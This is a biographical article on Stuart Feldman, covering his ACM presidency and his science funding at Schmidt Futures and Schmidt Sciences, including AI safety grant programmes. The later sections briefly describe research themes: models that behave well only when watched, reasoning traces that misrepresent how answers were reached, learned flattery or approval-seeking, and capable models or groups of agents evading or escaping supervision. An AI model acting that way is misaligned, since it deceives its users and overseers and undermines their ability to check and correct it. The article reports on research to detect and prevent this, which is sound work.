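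Two years later he stood for president against Telle Whitney, who led an institute for women in computing. Communications of the ACM, the society's monthly magazine, reported in 2006 that he won by 5,294 votes to 3,325, or about 61% of the vote. Wendy Hall became vice president and Alain Chesnais secretary and treasurer. All three terms ran from 1 July 2006 to 30 June 2008, so Feldman changed employers either shortly before he took office or during his first year.

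The president of ACM is an elected volunteer. A paid staff under chief executive John White ran the society day to day, and boards of other volunteers took charge of publications, education and conferences. In Feldman's first year, ACM took in $60.7 million, mostly from conferences, publications and members' dues, and spent $48.7 million. His name is on the annual reports for both years, but other people did much of the work they describe.

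ACM expanded abroad during Feldman's presidency. In his first year, it set up task forces for China and India, and the China task force met twice. ACM also agreed with Tsinghua University to open an office in Beijing, as Feldman reported in Communications of the ACM. The office opened in December 2007, hosted by the university, and more than 300 people joined ACM through it in the first six months. They were a small share of ACM's total membership, which Feldman put at a record 89,000 in his second report in Communications of the ACM. By then the India task force had met to discuss how ACM could be useful to computing there, and ACM had a plan for the next few years but no office in India.

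In *Thank You*, his farewell after almost seventeen years as chief executive, White wrote that the effort to make ACM international began under Feldman and his predecessor, David Patterson, but "really grew under the leadership of Wendy Hall", who followed Feldman as president. White had worked with all three. By the time White retired, Americans no longer made up the majority of members.

Feldman probably inherited the redesign of *Communications*. His first annual report describes the effort to revive the magazine as having "remained in full swing", which suggests it had started before that year. Volunteers and focus groups worked on the plan, and the new version appeared as his term ended. It had six sections: news, viewpoints, practice, contributed articles, review articles and research highlights. The editors of *Queue*, another ACM magazine, took charge of the practice section, which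 was for people who build and run real systems.

In his last month as ACM president, Feldman wrote a letter, *A New Beginning, A Fond Farewell*, for the first redesigned issue of *Communications of the ACM*. He called the redesign one of the biggest improvements of his presidency. He wanted the magazine to cover what was new in research and what would be ready to affect practice "in a year or two".

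Companies also paid for increases in ACM's prize money. The Turing Award, the most prestigious in computing, rose from $100,000 to $250,000 when Google joined Intel, the existing sponsor. Google also paid for larger prizes for young researchers and doctoral theses, and IBM raised the Software System Award to $35,000. Google and IBM each employed Feldman at some point between 2006 and 2007. In his report, he thanked the companies for their generosity but didn't say who had asked for the money, so crediting him with the increase or suspecting a conflict of interest would be a guess.

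Infosys (2007), an Indian software company, announced on 20 August that its charitable foundation would fund the ACM-Infosys Foundation Award, a new annual prize of $150,000 for young computer scientists and system developers. The company's chief executive, S. Gopalakrishnan, wanted to reward people for recent work while they were still young, and he hoped the winners would inspire students to choose computing. Feldman welcomed the award on ACM's behalf, and Juris Hartmanis, a 1993 Turing Award winner, led the selection committee.

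*Integrative Computing Education and Research (ICER)* (2005), the report of a workshop held eight months before Feldman became ACM president, found that computer science had become much less popular at American universities since 2001. Enrolment was at its lowest since the early 1970s, although forecasters expected employers to need many more computing workers. Educators blamed the collapse of the dot-com companies, the movement of jobs abroad, stale courses and the "geek" image.

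Feldman thought computing's image was a large part of the trouble. In his farewell letter he complained that too many people believed "the bloom is off the rose", even though new inventions kept arriving. He hoped that awards and press coverage would make the field more visible. ACM's Education Board studied the decline and began to revise the society's recommended courses, and the Computer Science Teachers Association ran workshops on school teaching. The US National Science Foundation gave $850,000 to WGBH, a public television station in Boston, and its partner, ACM, for a two-year project. They were to study how high school students, especially Latina girls and African American boys, saw computing, and to test messages that might change their minds.

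None of this had produced a measurable result by June 2008. "We have planted the seeds", Feldman wrote, and he told members to look for growth in the coming years.

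## Science funding and AI safety at Schmidt Futures and Schmidt Sciences

### From the Schmidt fund to Schmidt Sciences

Feldman later worked for the philanthropic organisations of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife Wendy. His titles there are confusing because the Schmidts have used the name Schmidt Sciences twice, first for part of their private foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. An undated profile from CITRIS, a technology research centre that four University of California campuses share, calls Feldman the head of Schmidt Sciences at the fund. He advised on scientific activities, arranged grants and planned fellowship and engineering programmes.

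He then became chief scientist of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture that the Schmidts founded in 2017. He held that post by January 2020 and still held it in January 2022. The exact dates of the two posts are less clear than their order, which is supported by his board membership at the AACSB, an association of business schools. The profile from his time at the fund lists him as a current AACSB board member, while the CITRIS announcement that he was joining its advisory board lists him as a former one and as chief scientist of Schmidt Futures.

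The Schmidts launched the present Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit, in 2024. Axios reported the launch on 17 January, according to Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates*. In their launch statement, the couple said that Schmidt Sciences had evolved from five years of science work at Schmidt Futures and that Feldman would lead it as president and chief scientist. The nonprofit funds work on AI and computing, astrophysics and space, biology, and climate, and programmes that span the sciences.

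Feldman still used both titles in June 2026, but by November Schmidt Sciences listed him only as president. He may have given up the post of chief scientist, or Schmidt Sciences may just have shortened his entry. The entry describes his duties in almost the same words as CITRIS's notice from the Schmidt Futures years, so it is poor evidence of how his work has changed.

The launch also gave the science programmes a more conventional legal structure. InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, describes Schmidt Futures as an initiative of a for-profit company, Futures Action Network LLC, with money from Schmidt organisations such as the fund. In 2022 Politico and the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, scrutinised Schmidt Futures over indirect funding connected with the Biden administration, criticising the Schmidts' influence on government. Feldman was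 a senior figure there at the time, but his job was to run research programmes.

### The funding approach

On 15 January 2020, Feldman explained Schmidt Futures to the Board on Research Data and Information, a US National Academies board whose work Schmidt Futures helped to fund. His slides, *Schmidt Futures* (Feldman, 2020), described a mandate to take risks on people and their ideas, and a focus on "exceptional talent with limited track records". They also listed openness, mentoring and a search for partners. He wrote that Schmidt Futures was young and expected to start programmes and adjust them as it learned.

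The slides call this a "risk transfer strategy". A public agency that backs an unknown researcher on an unlikely project has to answer for the money if the project fails, whereas a private donor can absorb the loss, and the public still benefits if the project works. The phrase was probably not Feldman's own, since Schmidt Futures used much the same words in its standard description of itself.

His description of the science programmes is more specific. Each one started from a thesis, a belief about what was holding research back or what would help it:

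| Thesis | What Schmidt Futures funded or planned |
|---|---|
| Creative ideas go unused because really new work is difficult and risky | More than 20 small early-stage projects |
| Universities must change to make full use of modern software and AI | Different approaches at five universities |
| Shared resources can have a huge impact | Very large data storage, and a platform for labelling types of human cell |
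| Climate forecasts will become more credible if researchers work on the hard scientific problems | A virtual institute for modelling the Earth, with 19 proposals under review |

The emphasis on short track records applied more to some programmes than to others. Rise looked for promising people aged 15 to 17 anywhere in the world. But three of the four talent programmes in science were for postdoctoral researchers, who have usually come through several rounds of selection. There was little doubt that they could do research, so Schmidt Futures was mainly taking a chance on what they would do next.

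Six other projects used AI to drive what Feldman called the "outer loop of research". He probably meant the cycle of choosing an experiment, studying the result and using it to choose the next one. The projects' subjects included new antibiotics, chemical catalysts and climate models.

### Engineers for research software

At Bell Labs, Feldman had rewritten a colleague's bad scientific software. On 18 January 2022, Schmidt Futures (2022) announced the Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, a programme to improve such software. It pays professional engineers to work with researchers at Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins and the University of Washington.

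Most researchers write programs without much training in software engineering. A program may be good enough for its author's first results but unstable or out of date when somebody wants to use it for another experiment. Georgia Tech explained that ordinary grants often treat software as a by-product of research and provide little money for it. A typical project can't afford an engineer's time.

Schmidt Futures committed $40 million. Each university's centre was to receive $2 million a year for five years, according to GeekWire's *University of Washington joins $40M campaign to enlist more software engineers*. The universities hire the engineers, who work under a faculty director and an engineering lead. Schmidt Futures was responsible for finding projects and coordinating the centres. The engineers are meant to write code that other researchers can use and extend for several years.

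The University of Washington planned to hire seven software engineers, two of them senior, and a few data scientists and designers. Its leaders told GeekWire that researchers on campus already wanted more than 35 engineers and could pay for them. This complicates Georgia Tech's explanation, because funding was not the only obstacle. Washington had lacked a place where engineers from different fields could work together and build a career. A single laboratory may need an engineer for only a few months, and few people would leave a software company for that. A centre can offer a longer job by moving the engineer from one project to the next.

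Astronomy was one of the fields Washington had in mind. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory was expected to detect 30 billion stars and galaxies and produce tens of petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The brightness and colour of exploding stars help astronomers work out how far away those stars are and how fast the universe is expanding. Writing software to find them in so much noisy, incomplete data is a hard engineering problem as well as an astronomical one.

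In the announcement, Feldman said the institute would speed up discovery by supporting "longer term platforms and systems", along with open science and access to powerful computing. This matches the 2020 thesis about shared resources and fits his description of his own work as "glue", though it is unclear from the announcement who had the idea for the institute.

The institute is small compared with the problem. Washington alone wanted about five times as many engineers as it was going to hire. Five years is also short for a programme meant to keep software in use, since code can fall into neglect again when funding for its engineers ends. Schmidt Sciences took over the institute from Schmidt Futures, and its *Virtual Institute for Scientific Software* still lists "more sustainable scientific software" as an aim. By 2026, Schmidt Sciences was also offering the institute's engineers to researchers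 who applied for its AI safety grants.

### The AI Safety Science programme

Those grants began on 11 February 2025, when Schmidt Sciences announced a programme called AI Safety Science. According to its announcement, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), Schmidt Sciences chose 27 projects, averaging about $370,000 each. The projects were meant to develop better ways of testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that the models would cause less harm, make fewer errors and be harder to misuse.

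The announcement gave three reasons for the programme: existing safety tests were limited, there was too little money for research on future risks, and university researchers lacked the resources to contribute. Feldman said that "addressing these gaps now is essential" if future AI systems were to be safe and benefit society. He called the programme "a movement to energize the scientific community into action". Michael Belinsky, who led it, said that philanthropy, AI companies and governments were all underfunding the field.

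Two outside organisations supplied resources that universities often cannot afford. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided computing power, and OpenAI provided access to its models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Researchers can use an API to ask a model thousands of questions and study the answers, but they normally cannot see the calculations inside the model. Research on those calculations has to use models that their developers have published.

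OpenAI was therefore helping researchers look for faults in its own products. One of the grantees, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, was also on OpenAI's board. Other grantees included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about its risks, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists the projects by title. Two of them deal with contamination, which happens when test questions are in a model's training data, so that a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. One looks for signs of contamination inside the model. The other, judging by its title, is about distinguishing contamination from a model's legitimate ability to apply what it has learned to similar questions.

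Twelve of the 27 titles mention agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks. Small error rates matter more for agents because the errors add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. The title of one project, "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents", refers to a rate of 99.999%. At that rate, the agent would complete the same task without a mistake about 99.9% of the time.

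A second group of 20 projects studied inference-time compute, the computing that a model does while it works on an answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to check what the model is doing. This check is useful only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which it does not always do. Stanford University's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award* describes a project that Syrgkanis is running with Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon to make such explanations more trustworthy. Another project in the group looks for Hawthorne effects, which are changes in behaviour caused by being watched, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them and still be unsafe.

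By the time of these awards, the programme had become the Science of Trustworthy AI. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 from the programme's 2025 round to study whether models reason towards a conclusion they already favour, as people often do.

On 30 July 2025, Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced that it would also join the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads. The partners, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, planned to direct up to $20 million to research on keeping AI systems in line with human values. Mark Greaves, who runs AI and advanced computing at Schmidt Sciences, spoke for the organisation.

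### The 2026 calls

In 2026 the Science of Trustworthy AI programme invited new proposals for much larger grants. Applicants could request up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more, over one to three years. A single $5 million grant would equal half the whole first round. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in ambitious proposals in the higher range.

The programme funds universities and nonprofits because AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. It argues that companies have stronger reasons to improve their products than to do basic safety research, whose benefits are spread widely and may take years to appear.

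Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, which does not carry Feldman's name, sets out the research questions. It compares current AI development to alchemy, because developers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope that good properties will emerge.

The first of its three aims is to understand and predict misalignment, which happens when a system does not behave as its developers or users intended. The agenda separates two causes. Suppose developers want a helpful model and reward it for answers that users rate highly. If users give high ratings to flattery, the developers have rewarded the wrong thing, which the agenda calls misspecification. If the users in training give high ratings only to answers that really help, the model could still learn to seek approval rather than to help, because both would earn the same reward. This is underspecification, and it may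 go unnoticed until the model is used by someone who would rather hear something false.

The second aim is to improve tests and find ways to correct what a model has learned so that the correction lasts in new situations. A good test must measure the intended property, predict how the model will behave in real use, and remain informative after developers start training models to do well on it. According to the call, proposals for new tests were unlikely to succeed without a credible argument that the tests would be valid.

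The third aim concerns AI systems that are better at a task than the people supervising them. If nobody can check a long proof or program as a whole, people might divide it into parts they can check, or judge a debate between two models arguing opposite sides. The agenda includes research on when such methods work and when a capable model can evade them. It also covers groups of agents, which could cooperate to escape supervision even if each one seemed safe when tested alone.

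Schmidt Sciences backed two smaller calls for research proposals in the same year. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) describes a pilot programme in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, that seeks ways to detect deception and make models more truthful. The other call, announced on 11 June in Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), funds research on large numbers of interacting AI agents. It offers up to $10 million in total, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind's partners in the call are the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency, with support from Google's charitable arm. Schmidt Sciences cited, as one of the inspirations for the call, a Google DeepMind paper that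 considers the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from networks of specialised systems rather than from a single model.

| Call | Size of each grant | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above | 17 May |
| AI interpretability | $300,000 to $1 million | 26 May |
| Multi-agent safety | Up to $300,000, or up to $1 million | 9 August |

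Schmidt Sciences promised decisions on the Trustworthy AI proposals by summer 2026. Its news page listed no awards as of 1 October. That page also omits the 20 earlier grants on inference-time compute, so Schmidt Sciences may have chosen the winners without announcing them there.

### Feldman's statements on AI

At Schmidt Futures, Feldman spoke about AI mainly as a way to speed up research. He did so at the launch of a $148 million fellowship programme to help postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering use AI. The programme began at nine universities, including Imperial College London, where it would fund up to twenty fellows a year for up to six years. Wilson reported in *Schmidt Futures selects Imperial for $148M initiative to accelerate AI research* that Feldman predicted "an immediate acceleration of AI applications across several disciplines". He expected the fellows to do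 research faster and on a larger scale, and to find new uses for AI in their fields.

The 2025 safety announcement added a concern about what AI systems might do without better testing, but Feldman spoke there in general terms. He did not say which dangers worried him most, how likely he thought they were or whether governments should regulate AI. Eric Schmidt, not Feldman, warned in the same announcement that AI might act against human values.

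Feldman said even less about AI in his letter for Schmidt Sciences' *2025 Impact Report*, published in 2026. He mentioned it only once, when he listed the Trustworthy AI programme among the milestones of the first two years. Most of the letter is about science in general, which he said was under pressure from limited resources and "rising skepticism". He argued that science does best when funders trust researchers "to pursue questions that matter", much as he had argued in 2020 for betting on people. The report's more dramatic language, about a new renaissance and AI that solves decades-old problems, is in a separate letter by the Schmidts.

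He was due to discuss AI at greater length in a public lecture at Oxford's Sheldonian Theatre on 17 June 2026. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Schmidt AI in Science Annual Lecture 2026* (2026) gives the title as "Steering the Disruption: AI's Transformation of Science and the Role of Philanthropy". According to the abstract, scientists need to use AI to make real discoveries faster while preserving the rigour that gives science its credibility. It also refers to AI's "destabilising effects" on research and suggests philanthropy can steer the change towards broad benefits.

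This position is more cautious than Feldman's prediction about the fellowships, but it may not be entirely his own. The abstract gives the position of Schmidt Sciences, which also pays for the lecture series. The university published it before the event, so it shows what the lecture was meant to cover, but not which dangers to science Feldman described or what he thought a funder should do about them.
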